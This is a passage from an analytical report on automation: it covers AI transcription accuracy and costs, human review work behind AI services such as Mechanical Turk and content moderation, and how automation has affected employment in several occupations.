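| German administrative records, 1470 to 1805 | 56.3% | 48.8% |
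| Chinese pages from a historical collection | 83.5% | 92.4% |

Gemini did well on modern Chinese but badly on historical Chinese, so the language is only part of the difficulty. Most rows are based on about ten images, so small differences mean little. Each score covers a whole page, so a model that reads two columns in the wrong order can score terribly even if it recognises every character.

Boillet and colleagues gave Gemini a one-line instruction and left its extended reasoning on, which Humphries and Leddy found made transcription worse. A different setup might have lowered Gemini's error rate, but this one is unlikely to explain a rate of 50% or more.

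Slightly newer models also struggle with unusual material. *Impact of Iterative Fine-Tuning on Transcription Accuracy in Complex Historical Sanskrit Manuscripts* (2026) tested several. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had error rates of 35% to 51%, depending on the page layout. GPT-5.6 Terra had rates of 74% to 79%, and Claude Sonnet 5 did even worse on the hardest layouts.

A single failure can distort an average. *ATHAAR* (2026) describes a line of medieval Arabic in which the scribe stretched out a stroke. Gemini 3 Flash transcribed the line as 4,037 characters instead of 11. This one line raised the model's error rate on that group of manuscripts from 18.9% to 74.3%. Such a mistake is easy to catch automatically, because no line of handwriting is that long.

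Purpose-built recognisers can still beat general models where there are enough labelled pages. In Boillet and colleagues' test, a small model called Churro had an error rate of 24% on historical Greek, compared with 46% for Gemini, though Churro was trained on the collection that supplied the test pages. *Introducing Text Titan II* (Prokop, 2026) reports that Transkribus's new model, trained on more than 250 million words, makes about 47% fewer character errors than the previous one, so the 8% rate from 2025 is probably out of date.

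### From old letters to office forms

Insurers and tax offices also receive a lot of printed paper, and models rank differently on it than on handwriting. Li, Ma and colleagues report scores from OmniDocBench, which tests how well models convert mostly printed pages into structured text. General models scored between 83.8 and 93.7 out of 100, while a selection of systems built for documents scored between 93.3 and 96.9. Every system above 95 was small, with at most 1.2 billion parameters. On the handwriting in WildHandBench, by contrast, the top six were all general models.

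An office may therefore do best with a small document model for typed invoices and a general model for handwritten notes. Small models can also run on the office's own computers, so confidential papers can stay in the building. In November 2026 Japan's National Diet Library released free text-recognition software that runs on an ordinary laptop and handles handwriting and tables, according to XenoSpectrum's *国立国会図書館の無料OCRが大幅進化、GPU不要で手書き文字や英文、表の読み取りにも対応* (2026). Firms can also rent document services from Google and Microsoft, which offer separate tools for reading text, analysing layout and extracting tables or form fields.

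A general model can be too slow for some jobs. Boillet and colleagues timed Gemini 3 Pro on five documents, and it took at least 43 seconds on each, including a 68-word paragraph. That is too slow for a postal sorting machine, which has a fraction of a second per letter, but fast enough for an insurer settling a claim over several days.

Forms have features that tests on letters barely cover. Many are tables, the category on which models scored lowest in WildHandBench. *Gemini as Transcriber* cites an analysis of a 1930s visitors' register in which a customised version of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, misread 12% of dates, 27% of names and 36% of places. Forms also contain blanks. The developers of olmOCR 2, a document model, found that a programming error had left blank pages out of its training, and that the model invented text when given one. Fixing the error did not change its benchmark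 scores, because the benchmark did not test for this problem.

These tests mostly score characters, words and table cells, whereas a claims office needs to know how many whole forms it can process without a person. The two can be very different. Suppose a form has 20 one-word boxes, and Humphries's three models flag words and miss errors as often as they did on the old letters. If the boxes are independent, the chance that the models flag nothing on a form is

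$$(1 - 0.037)^{20} \approx 47\%$$

About 0.34% of the words that the models did not flag were wrong, so roughly 7% of the forms that went straight through would contain at least one mistake. The bank that used LeCun's cheque reader accepted about half its cheques automatically and misread about 2% of those. A modern office would probably do better than 7%, because its forms are clearer than 200-year-old letters and its mistakes tend to cluster on a few bad forms. But a word error rate well below 1% does not by itself mean that most forms can skip human review.

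### When to accept an answer

A clerk reads any form the software rejects. But if the software enters a plausible wrong amount, the firm may pay it, and nobody will look at the form again unless someone complains. Similarly, people who later use a medical record can see when a diagnosis is missing, but an invented one looks the same to them as a real one.

As with a spam filter, the threshold for accepting an answer unchecked should depend on the costs of checks and errors. If a clerk's check costs $3 and a wrong payment costs $500 to fix, the firm should skip the check only when the chance of error is below 0.6%. This requires a reliable estimate of the chance of error for each answer. LeCun's cheque reader calculated a score by comparing the valid ways to read the ink. A general model normally returns only text. The firm can ask it to mark doubtful words, but the Taylor and Fillmore editors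 found that Gemini tended not to report uncertainty. The model also assigns a probability to each piece of text, but that probability depends on both the ink and how well the words fit together, so an invented diagnosis that makes medical sense could score highly.

Another option is to check whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly. Mattingly (2026), in *Where the Readings Disagree*, ran a small handwriting model five times on each page, with some randomness in its choice of words. The software scored each word by the share of runs that agreed on it and flagged words below 50%. On a tenth-century Latin page, all five runs agreed on 71 of 96 words, and only 11 fell below the threshold. The method needs randomness because a model without it can repeat its mistakes. With Gemini's randomness set to zero, Humphries and Leddy got almost the same transcription every time, including the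 same mistakes.

Disagreement between different models is probably a better warning because their mistakes overlap less, though it still missed 33 of 139 errors. For forms, the best safeguards may be facts from outside the image. A customer number should exist in the firm's records, and the items on an invoice should add up to the total.

Even the arithmetic check can pass a wrong transcription. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (Guo, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) found that models sometimes corrected students' mistakes in mathematics instead of copying them. Most of the models it tested are old, but Gemini 3 Pro still corrected some historical spellings. If a supplier adds up an invoice wrongly, a model that does this might write down the correct total instead of the one on the invoice, and the check would pass. It is safer to have the model read each amount from a separate image, so that it cannot work out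 the total from the other figures.

A firm has to test whatever signal it uses on its own forms, and test it again whenever the model changes, which may not be the firm's choice. A reader commenting on Humphries's follow-up noted that Google had already shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro used for the main transcription.

### A cent a page

Using Gemini 3 Pro cost Humphries and Leddy about one cent per page. A model breaks both pictures and text into units called tokens, and its supplier charges for each. A page used about 1,700 input tokens, at $2 per million, and 500 output tokens, at $12 per million:

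$$1{,}700 \times \frac{\$2}{1{,}000{,}000} + 500 \times \frac{\$12}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.0094$$

At that price, 5,000 pages cost about $47. For comparison, the Postal Service paid about 2.8 cents in 1995 for a keyer to type part of one address.

If the price of transcription fell by 90%, transcribing the 5,000 pages would cost less than $5. The total cost would fall by much less, because a person still has to check the doubtful words. Humphries's method flags about 7.5 words per page. This table assumes that checking each flagged word takes five seconds, that the checker earns $20 an hour, and that all three models cost the same.

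| Cost per page | Now | After a tenfold fall in AI prices |
|---|---|---|
| Three models | 2.8 cents | 0.3 cents |
| Person checking flagged words | 20.8 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Total | 23.6 cents | 21.1 cents |

The cheaper models would cut the total by only 11%. Halving the number of flagged words would cut it by 44%, even if AI prices stayed the same.

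## The people who handle what the machine cannot, 2005 to 2026

A person can check a doubtful word in a transcription in seconds, but a firm first has to find that person and show them the word. Since 2005, a program has been able to do both by itself. The people who do such work include labellers, who make the examples that models learn from; reviewers, who settle cases that a system in use could not; and remote operators, who help robots that get stuck. Content moderators are reviewers who decide whether posts break a social network's rules.

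One person may do several kinds of this work. In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) describe Lakshya, a former mechanical engineer in Delhi who was paralysed in an accident and could not find another job. Lakshya sorted news stories, checked adult content, compared British and Indian voices, and taught chatbots to tell a question from a statement. Lakshya completed about 30,000 tasks in a month, working almost 200 hours at over 150 tasks an hour.

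### How a program hires a person

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk to the public in November 2005. The company's own shop had many duplicate product pages, and its engineers had given up on finding them with AI. Mechanical Turk is named after an 18th-century chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside.

Programs routinely send requests to other programs and wait for the results. With Mechanical Turk, a program could send the same kind of request and a person would answer it. *The Mechanical Turk and Searle's Chinese Room* (2007) quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, explaining that if a task is easy for people and very hard for a computer, the computer "calls a human".

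The request contains a question and the terms for answering it. A sample in AWS's *HIT*, a technical page from Amazon's cloud-computing division, offers 25 cents for choosing a picture. It requires answers from five people and gives each of them five minutes. The offer expires after a day. The customer has a day to reject each answer, after which Amazon automatically pays the worker.

Five answers cost $1.25 plus Amazon's fee, but the program can take a majority vote. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time:

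$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{5-k} \approx 0.94$$

The vote helps less when the picture itself is misleading, because the workers then tend to make the same mistake.

Amazon later built a similar process into Augmented AI, a service for firms that already have a model. The software sends every answer below the firm's confidence threshold to a reviewer. According to AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Textract*, it can also request a review when a particular field is missing from a form. The reviewer sees the document on a web page, and the software saves the answer where the firm's other programs can use it. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI Documentation* adds that a firm can send people a random sample of answers instead, which can reveal mistakes the model made with high confidence.

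Remote operators who point a stuck robot arm to a better grasp do a job similar to labelling pictures, but under more time pressure. The arm may stand idle until they answer, so the employer needs someone on duty, whereas pictures can wait overnight. Engineers can keep the answers from both jobs as training examples.

### Services that looked automatic

Customers rarely see this work. In 2016 Uber began asking drivers to take selfies, which software compared with the photograph on file. Gray and Suri imagine a driver who shaves off his beard, so the pictures no longer match and the software suspends his account. A worker in Hyderabad then has a short time to compare the two photographs and decide whether the driver can pick up his passenger. Gray and Suri did not watch anyone do these checks, but they report that workers made this decision for about one in 100 US pickups, or roughly 13,000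 a day.

Those checks were essential to the service but didn't take much labour. If each took a minute, 27 people working eight-hour days could have done them all.

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops may have relied heavily on people. Cameras and shelf sensors record what customers take, and Amazon charges them after they leave. In April 2024 the news site The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India watched and labelled videos from the shops. A former worker on the project told the site that 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review in 2022, against a target of 50. Amazon called this inaccurate. It said that staff mainly labelled videos to improve the software, and checked only a small minority of purchases where the software was unsure.

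The dispute is partly about what counts as relying on people. A worker who labels a video after the customer has been charged is training the next version of the software, while one who settles a purchase the software is unsure about is doing a cashier's work. Amazon did not publish the share of purchases that people settled, so outsiders cannot check either account.

### Inside the crowd

Gray and Suri spent five years, starting in 2013, studying who does such work. Their team interviewed more than 200 people, collected tens of thousands of survey responses in the United States and India, and ran dozens of experiments. They studied four platforms: Mechanical Turk; a similar internal system at Microsoft, where Gray and Suri both worked; the sales-research firm LeadGenius; and the captioning site Amara.

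Gray and Suri found no reliable count of the workforce. The estimates they cite for the United States range from 1.25 million people to about 20 million, and all cover on-demand work in general, including driving for Uber. Counting registered accounts doesn't help much either, because most people try the work and leave. Gray and Suri found that a small core did most of the tasks, with roughly 20% of the workers doing 80% of the work. At that ratio, a worker in the core does on average 16 times as much as a worker outside it.

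Pay varied widely. Joan, who lived in Houston and cared for her elderly mother, made about $40 in a ten-hour day, partly by judging whether photographs that users had reported were obscene. That is $4 an hour, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Kumuda, in Chennai, made about $350 a month, more than her husband earned as a repairman. Gray and Suri say that experienced workers could earn about as much per hour as in an ordinary service job. The book gives individual earnings more often than averages, so it is hard to tell how many people earned that much.

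Between 46% and 71% of workers, depending on the platform, said money was their main reason for doing the work. The rest mostly wanted experience, new skills or control over their time. Some valued the anonymity, since a customer who sees only an identification number cannot reject someone for being disabled or female.

The same anonymity made workers easy to mistreat. According to a review of the book in Jotwell, a law journal, they spent unpaid hours looking for tasks and could lose their pay or their account through an automated decision they could not appeal. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, adds that Amazon's security system could ban members of one household for sharing an internet connection. Kauffman worked on the platform and became an organiser for Turkopticon, a workers' group. Gray later told a Council on Foreign Relations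 meeting that "ghost work" refers to these conditions rather than to the tasks (*The Robots are Coming, but We'll Still Have a Global Digital Underclass*).

### Why the last mile keeps moving

Gray and Suri argue that this work is not just a stage on the way to full automation. Once engineers have used people's answers to automate one task, the firm and its customers want something harder, which again needs people.

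New technology also creates work that nobody needed before. Facebook and Twitter had to moderate huge numbers of posts only because the web had let so many people publish them. The world also changes after a model is trained. During a 2012 US presidential debate, Mitt Romney's phrase "binders full of women" rose quickly up Twitter's list of popular topics, and Twitter needed people to work out quickly whether this was a hack, a fault or genuine interest.

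Gray and Suri conclude that we "can't be sure" the last mile will ever be finished. Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that the desire to eliminate human labour "always generates new tasks for humans". Their examples support the more cautious claim well. They show that new tasks keep appearing, but not that these need as many people as the old ones, or that the same people can do them.

### A model with no last mile

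*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model that divides all labour into two kinds. Most people produce ordinary goods and services. The others do "structured human-data work", which includes evaluating and auditing AI, handling its exceptions and writing the standards for judging it. Their work builds up a stock of capability that makes everyone else more productive.

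Part of that stock goes out of date each year. An update to the AI model may break an old test, customers may start asking about something new, or the firm may change its policy. People have to replace what is lost. In the long run, the share of all labour that does this is

$$s = \frac{\gamma\delta}{\gamma\delta + (1-\alpha)(r+\delta)}$$

where $\delta$ is the fraction of the stock that goes out of date each year, $\gamma$ is the percentage rise in output from 1% more capability, $\alpha$ is capital's share in production and $r$ is the discount rate. With $\delta = 0.16$, $\gamma = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.36$ and $r = 0.04$, the share is 0.008/0.136, or 5.9%.

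Ansari and colleagues drew 200,000 random combinations of values from ranges they considered cautious and got an average of 5.85%. That share of the about 160 million people who work in the United States would be more than nine million.

The share is above zero whenever $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are, but it can be very small. If only 1% of the stock went out of date each year, the share in the example would fall to 1.5%. The ranges are also assumed, not measured. Ansari and colleagues suggest measuring the share from job advertisements but leave this to later research.

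A more serious problem is that the model rules out the main way the work could disappear. In the model, only human labour can add to the stock, so AI never takes over any of the evaluation. Better tools don't reduce the share of people needed either, because the term for how much capability each worker produces cancels out of the formula. If one reviewer with good software could do the work of ten, the predicted share would stay the same.

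The paper lists no affiliations for its authors, but it mentions "our platform data" on contracts and hourly rates, which suggests a link to a business that arranges this kind of work. Such a business would benefit if customers believed the work was permanent.

### The case for a shrinking remainder

When Gray and Suri began their research, the engineers building these systems assumed that the workers would no longer be needed once the AI worked properly. The need for workers can shrink even if the AI remains imperfect. Total human labour is the number of cases multiplied by the share that goes to people and the time each one takes. If the number of cases grows fivefold while the share falls from 10% to 1%, the labour halves, provided the time per case stays the same. At the US Postal Service, the number of people keying addresses fell from more than 25,000 to about 730, although the machines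 still cannot read some addresses.

General models strengthen this case. In 2015, the Social Media Collective post predicted that the hardest problems in automation would take at least several decades to solve. At the time, automating a new task usually meant paying a crowd to label thousands of examples. With a general model, a few staff may be enough to write the instructions and check a sample of the results.

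The Postal Service example is a weak test of Gray and Suri's argument, though, because it follows one task, and they never claimed that each task would keep needing people. Testing their argument requires looking at what the employers of this labour do next.

### From cents a task to expert pay

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026 and closed the service on 30 September, giving no specific reason. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that firms can no longer send Augmented AI reviews to Mechanical Turk workers either. Some insurance and travel companies still depended on the service and had about five weeks to find a replacement, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

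The closure is weaker evidence than it seems that less work is left for people. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, told CNBC that Amazon had neglected the platform for years while workers moved to its rivals. News reports also cite a 2023 Swiss study that found up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers using AI, but it tested only one task, summarising medical abstracts, which suits a language model unusually well. Still, if workers pass a task to a chatbot, the customer might as well use the chatbot directly.

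Demand has shifted towards specialists. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as companies that now supply people to train and evaluate models. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 general labellers and said it would increase its specialist "tutors" tenfold. The next month Mercor, which recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers, said it was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour.

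Those rates are about 20 times what Joan earned. But at $85 an hour, $1.5 million pays for only about 17,600 hours, or roughly 35 minutes a day for each contractor. Most of these people probably work only occasionally, like the crowd that Gray and Suri studied.

Gray and Suri were therefore right that new human work would follow the old, but it often goes to different people. Kauffman turned to Mechanical Turk in 2015 because a serious illness made working from home necessary. Someone in that position who has spent years labelling photographs cannot easily switch to checking a model's medical advice.

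### Moderators at Meta and TikTok

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is moving most of its content moderation to AI, although constant changes in slang, politics and the rules ought to make people hard to replace. In March 2026 it said it would cut back on outside moderation companies, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that by June language models handled about half of the reviews that people used to do, and that Meta planned to raise this above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The 90% is a share of review work, though the headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) presents it as a share of staff.

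Meta trained its moderation models partly on decisions that human reviewers had made in earlier appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

Meta says that in tests its models made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting on posts that break the rules, and found 10% more violations. But *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the models miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Both accounts could be true, because the models could do well on average and still do poorly in smaller languages. Error rates by language would help settle the question, but Meta has not published them.

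Even on Meta's figures, people will still have many mistakes to correct. If the models take over 90% of reviews and make 13% fewer mistakes on them, total mistakes fall by only about 12%. According to Blogshop's *Meta Shifts Content Enforcement Toward AI-Driven Systems*, Meta says people will still handle appeals against account bans and decide when to involve the police. But *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian as reporting that some teams have lost half or two-thirds of their staff. If a team that corrects mistakes lost half its people, each remaining person would have about 1.8 times as many to correct. The employees say users already find it harder to get a wrong decision reversed.

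Counting job cuts can overstate how much work AI has taken over. When TikTok announced cuts to its British moderation teams in August 2025, it said some of the work would go to other European offices and outside contractors. In 2026 TikTok and Meta cut hundreds more moderation jobs in Ireland and Spain, again moving part of the work elsewhere, according to *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026). Neither company has published figures that separate the jobs AI replaced from those that moved.

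## What happened to the jobs that contained these tasks, 1990 to 2026

TikTok cut moderation jobs partly because software took over the work and partly because the company moved work to offices and contractors elsewhere. Changes in an occupation's total employment have even more causes, but the totals show which occupations have shrunk. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes these totals and ten-year projections. The figures for 2000 in this table are rounded.

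| Occupation | 2000 | Latest count | Projected change over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 510,000 | 131,800 (2025) | −25.5% |
| Postal mail sorters | 290,000 | 111,930 (about 2024) | −8.4% |
| Bank tellers | 500,000 | 339,200 (2025) | −13.2% |
| Hand packers | 1.1 million | 555,500 (2025) | −5.0% |
| Quality inspectors | 600,000 | about 600,000 (2023) | a loss of at most 13,200 jobs |
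| All occupations | | 170.3 million (2025) | +3.5% |

The 2025 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*, which covers 2025 to 2035. Those for mail sorters come from the previous edition, as republished by workxyz, a website that carries official data. Quality inspectors are not among the 30 occupations with the largest projected losses. The smallest loss on that list is 13,200 jobs, so the Bureau expects inspectors to lose no more than that, or about 2% of their jobs.

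Warehouse workers have no single row because the Bureau divides them among several occupations, including hand packers, stockers and freight movers. Stockers and freight movers are not on the list of large losses either. In 2018 the government moved stockers from office work to transport and grouped some inventory clerks with shipping clerks, so a long series for any of these jobs has a break in it.

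Surveys also differ in their totals, so comparisons over time are reliable only within one series. Data USA's *Tellers*, which uses a Census Bureau survey of households, reports 248,195 tellers in 2024. That is 91,000 fewer than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for 2025, a gap twice as large as the job loss the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for the next ten years.

The projections can be wrong too. Zippia, a careers website, quotes an earlier edition that projected a fall of 43,100 in the number of keyers, or 21.1%, which implies a starting point of about 204,000. That edition probably covered 2016 to 2026, but by 2025 the number had already fallen by 35%.

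### Why keyers lost more than tellers

Employment in a job falls most when the automated task made up nearly all of the work. If a machine saves a fraction $s$ of the time a job takes, the employer needs only $1-s$ times as many people to produce the same amount. Employment then stays level only if output grows by a factor of $1/(1-s)$.

| Share of the job's time that the machine saves | Growth in output needed to keep every job |
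|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Cabot Bank's deposit department was near the top of this table, and its volume grew more than enough to keep every job. No plausible growth in the mail could have saved most of the keyers' jobs at the Postal Service's encoding centers, which were near the bottom.

Automation can itself cause some of the growth by making a service cheaper. The economist James Bessen used bank tellers as an example. Cash machines took over much of the work of handing out money, and between 1988 and 2004 the average number of tellers in an urban branch fell from about 20 to 13. But branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them. Together, these changes would have reduced the number of tellers by only about 7%. The tellers who remained spent more of their time selling loans and other products.

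That growth did not last. eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026*, a blog post by a company that sells hiring tests, cites a Federal Reserve study that found 19% fewer US bank branches in 2024 than in 2014. In Data USA's figures, the number of tellers fell by 37.6% over the same ten years, though its page wrongly labels this an annual rate. If the number of tellers per branch had stayed the same, branch closures would have reduced the number of tellers by 19%, about half the actual fall. The rest came from fewer tellers at each branch.

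### Automation, falling demand and customers' own labour

Automation explains only part of the fall in teller jobs. Customers now photograph cheques with their phones and make transfers online. Software processes these requests, but the customer enters the details that a teller used to type. People also write far fewer cheques, so some of the work has disappeared.

Falling demand has probably cut more mail-sorting jobs than better machines have. Americans sent about 208 billion pieces of mail in 2000 and about 112 billion in 2024. If each sorter had handled the same number of pieces in both years, the fall in mail alone would have cut the workforce from 290,000 to about 156,000, a drop equal to three-quarters of the actual loss. The estimate is rough because parcels, which take more work than letters, now make up a larger share of the mail.

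The causes of job losses are hardest to separate in data entry. Character recognition replaced some keyers, but scanning also let employers send images of forms to typists in lower-wage countries. Web forms then let customers enter their own names and addresses, which left nothing to retype. The job counts do not show how many keyers each change replaced. Economists face the same problem when they study how AI has affected young workers' jobs since 2022.

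The official projections do not isolate the effect of automation either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics starts with forecasts of the population and the whole economy, works out how much each industry will produce, and then estimates how many people each occupation will employ.

An occupation can also shrink without many layoffs. According to eSkill, banks will need to fill about 26,800 teller posts a year even as the total falls, because so many tellers leave their jobs. The projected decline averages about 4,500 posts a year, so banks could make the cuts by leaving one vacancy in six or seven unfilled. People who would have taken those posts lose an opportunity, but they don't appear in any count of layoffs.

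### Which tasks are left

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that a job's pay after automation depends on whether the remaining tasks are harder or easier than the ones the machine took. How much of the job remains does not explain the change in pay. Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
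| Accounting clerks' hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks employed | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks' hourly pay, after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Accounting clerks used to spend much of their time on basic bookkeeping, such as recording transactions. Software took over much of this and left them with problems that require training to solve. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so pay rose. For inventory clerks, software took over the more demanding tasks, such as calculating prices and checking stock against specifications. They were left with counting, weighing and shelving, which almost anyone can do, so more people could enter the job and pay fell.

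The argument depends on each worker having to do all the tasks left in the job. If employers could easily give the hard tasks to one person and the easy ones to another, removing the easy ones would not change who qualifies for the rest. Cabot Bank's deposit department divided its work this way. The bank's exceptions department kept the work together and ended up with fewer and better-paid clerks, which fits the theory better.

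The theory also explains why a task can be hard for a robot but badly paid. Autor and Thompson point out that putting light items in boxes takes abilities at the frontier of automation. Nearly every adult has those abilities, so employers do not have to pay extra for them.

#### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test the theory on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson needed to score the difficulty of thousands of tasks. They assumed that experts develop special words for things that other people rarely discuss, so a task description that needs rare words probably describes expert work. They took word frequencies from a 1995 guide for teachers, which scores each word as

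$$10 \times (\log_{10} U + 4)$$

where $U$ is roughly how often the word appears per million words, with a reduction for words confined to a few subjects. "Color" scores 61 and "luminance" scores 30.5, which makes "luminance" about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtracted each score from 100 so that a higher number means more expertise. They then averaged the scores of the words in each task and of the tasks in each occupation.

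Word rarity is an imperfect measure of expertise. "Mop" is uncommon in print, but nobody needs training to understand it. Autor and Thompson partly corrected for this with a list of 3,000 words that nine- and ten-year-olds know. Managers still score too low because their official task descriptions use vague phrases like "prepare plans". Overall, occupations with higher scores paid more in both 1980 and 2018, even after allowing for workers' education.

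The study compared the government's job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared. A language model turned each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings had similar numbers. A task from 1977 counted as removed if it had no close match in 2018. File clerks, for example, stopped using keypunch machines to enter data on cards and started entering data into computers. A file clerk might see these as the same work on a newer machine, so the method probably overstates how much some jobs changed.

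#### Results for 303 occupations

Across 303 occupations, the results support the theory. Autor and Thompson measure expertise in standard deviations, a unit based on how much occupations differed in 1980. On that scale, electricians are about 1.3 units above proofreaders. If an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a unit, its pay typically rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, compared with similar occupations. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations whose number of tasks grew by 10% typically had 3.3% higher pay and about 15% more workers.

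These relationships are unlikely to be due to chance, but the change in expertise alone accounts for only about 4% of the differences between occupations in pay growth and 2% of those in employment growth. Demand is an obvious alternative explanation for what happened to the two kinds of clerk. Big shops and online retailers needed many more people to count and move stock. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that accounting clerks may have become so productive that firms had all the bookkeeping they needed.

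A further test supports the theory. Autor and Thompson identified the routine tasks in each job in 1977 and calculated how the job's expertise would change if all of them vanished. Where they predicted a rise in expertise, pay later rose and employment fell relative to other jobs, and the opposite happened where they predicted a fall. The prediction uses only the 1977 tasks, so later changes to the job cannot have influenced it.

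### Robots in local labour markets

Figures for an occupation don't show which workers lost a job and never found another. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* looks for those losses by comparing US commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. It tests whether zones with more industrial robots lost more jobs.

In NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market*, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each zone's exposure to robots by combining how quickly each of 19 industries adopted them in other countries between 1990 and 2007 with the share of the zone's jobs in that industry. They did not rely on local robot purchases because a factory might buy robots when local workers are scarce or business is booming, and either could affect employment directly. If carmakers abroad added ten robots per thousand workers, a zone with 20% of its jobs in car plants would have an exposure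 of two robots per thousand workers from that industry, while a zone with 2% would have 0.2.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's (2017) final estimate is that one more robot per thousand workers reduces the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Their working paper gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment and 0.25% to 0.5% for wages. If 60% of people work, a thousand workers belong to a population of about 1,670, and 0.2% of that is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot.

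Zones with high exposure and zones with low exposure had followed similar trends before 1990, which suggests that the exposed zones were not already in decline. The effect remained after Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and other computer equipment. But most robots then were fixed arms that welded or painted in factories, so the estimate does not measure how cameras or picking arms affect warehouse jobs.

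#### Studies with different results

Other studies agree more about factory jobs than about total employment. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) studied 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and found that robots raised productivity without significantly changing total hours worked, although less-skilled workers' share of those hours fell. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) compared German regions by their exposure to robots and found that manufacturing lost jobs but services gained about as many. Many factory workers kept their jobs and took on new tasks, while fewer young people started factory careers.

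Comparisons between firms can suggest that robots create jobs. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots employed about 10% more people as a result. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found similar growth among French adopters, but the adopters' competitors lost more jobs than the adopters gained. A firm with robots can sell at a lower price and take customers from a firm without them, so a study that looks only at adopters cannot measure the effect on the whole industry.

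### Displacement, reinstatement and "so-so" automation

Economists explain these mixed results by separating three effects of automation on work. Displacement is the loss of tasks that people used to do. MIT Sloan describes an opposing productivity effect, in which a cheaper process lets a firm lower its prices, sell more and hire people for the tasks it has not automated. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks for people, such as labelling pictures for AI or repairing warehouse robots.

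Reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, is large over long periods. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that between 2011 and 2023, 18% of US workers had jobs introduced since 1970. These jobs tend to pay well because they require new skills that few people have, which also means that displaced data entry keyers don't usually get them.

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is good enough to replace people but hardly better than them. If a worker costs $20 an hour, a machine that does the same work for $19 displaces as much labour as one that does it for $4, but it saves $1 an hour instead of $16. The firm with the $19 machine has little to pass on to its customers or spend on expansion, so workers lose the task, gain almost nothing from the productivity effect, and end up worse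 off than they would with the $4 machine.

By this standard, automated mail sorting was not so-so, because machines cut the cost of sorting 1,000 letters from $55 to $5. Many recent last-mile systems are closer to being so-so. A factory that buys an inspection system at exactly the minimum viable scale saves nothing. Amazon's stowing robots would save less than a fifth of the labour at their 2025 fault rate, even before counting the cost of the robots. Self-checkout tills are a common example, because part of the apparent saving is work that customers now do for free.

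### Amazon's robots and its hiring

Amazon employed about 1,576,000 people at the end of 2025, not counting contractors and temporary staff, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, puts the number of its robots at well over a million and perhaps 1.5 million. The two totals are not directly comparable, because most of the robots only carry things and around 350,000 of the employees work in offices.

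In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents about Amazon's plans. apicciano's *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots* quotes the newspaper as saying that Amazon's US workforce had more than tripled since 2018, to almost 1.2 million, and that its automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people by 2027. In the longer term, Amazon aimed to automate about 75% of its operations and might avoid some 600,000 hires. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Aims to Replace 600,000 Future Hires With Robots* adds that the company expected to save $12.6 billion in labour costs between 2025 and 2027.

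Those numbers are consistent with each other. If the avoided hires rose steadily to 160,000 over three years, they would total 240,000 worker-years at $52,500 each, a plausible cost for a US warehouse worker, including benefits.

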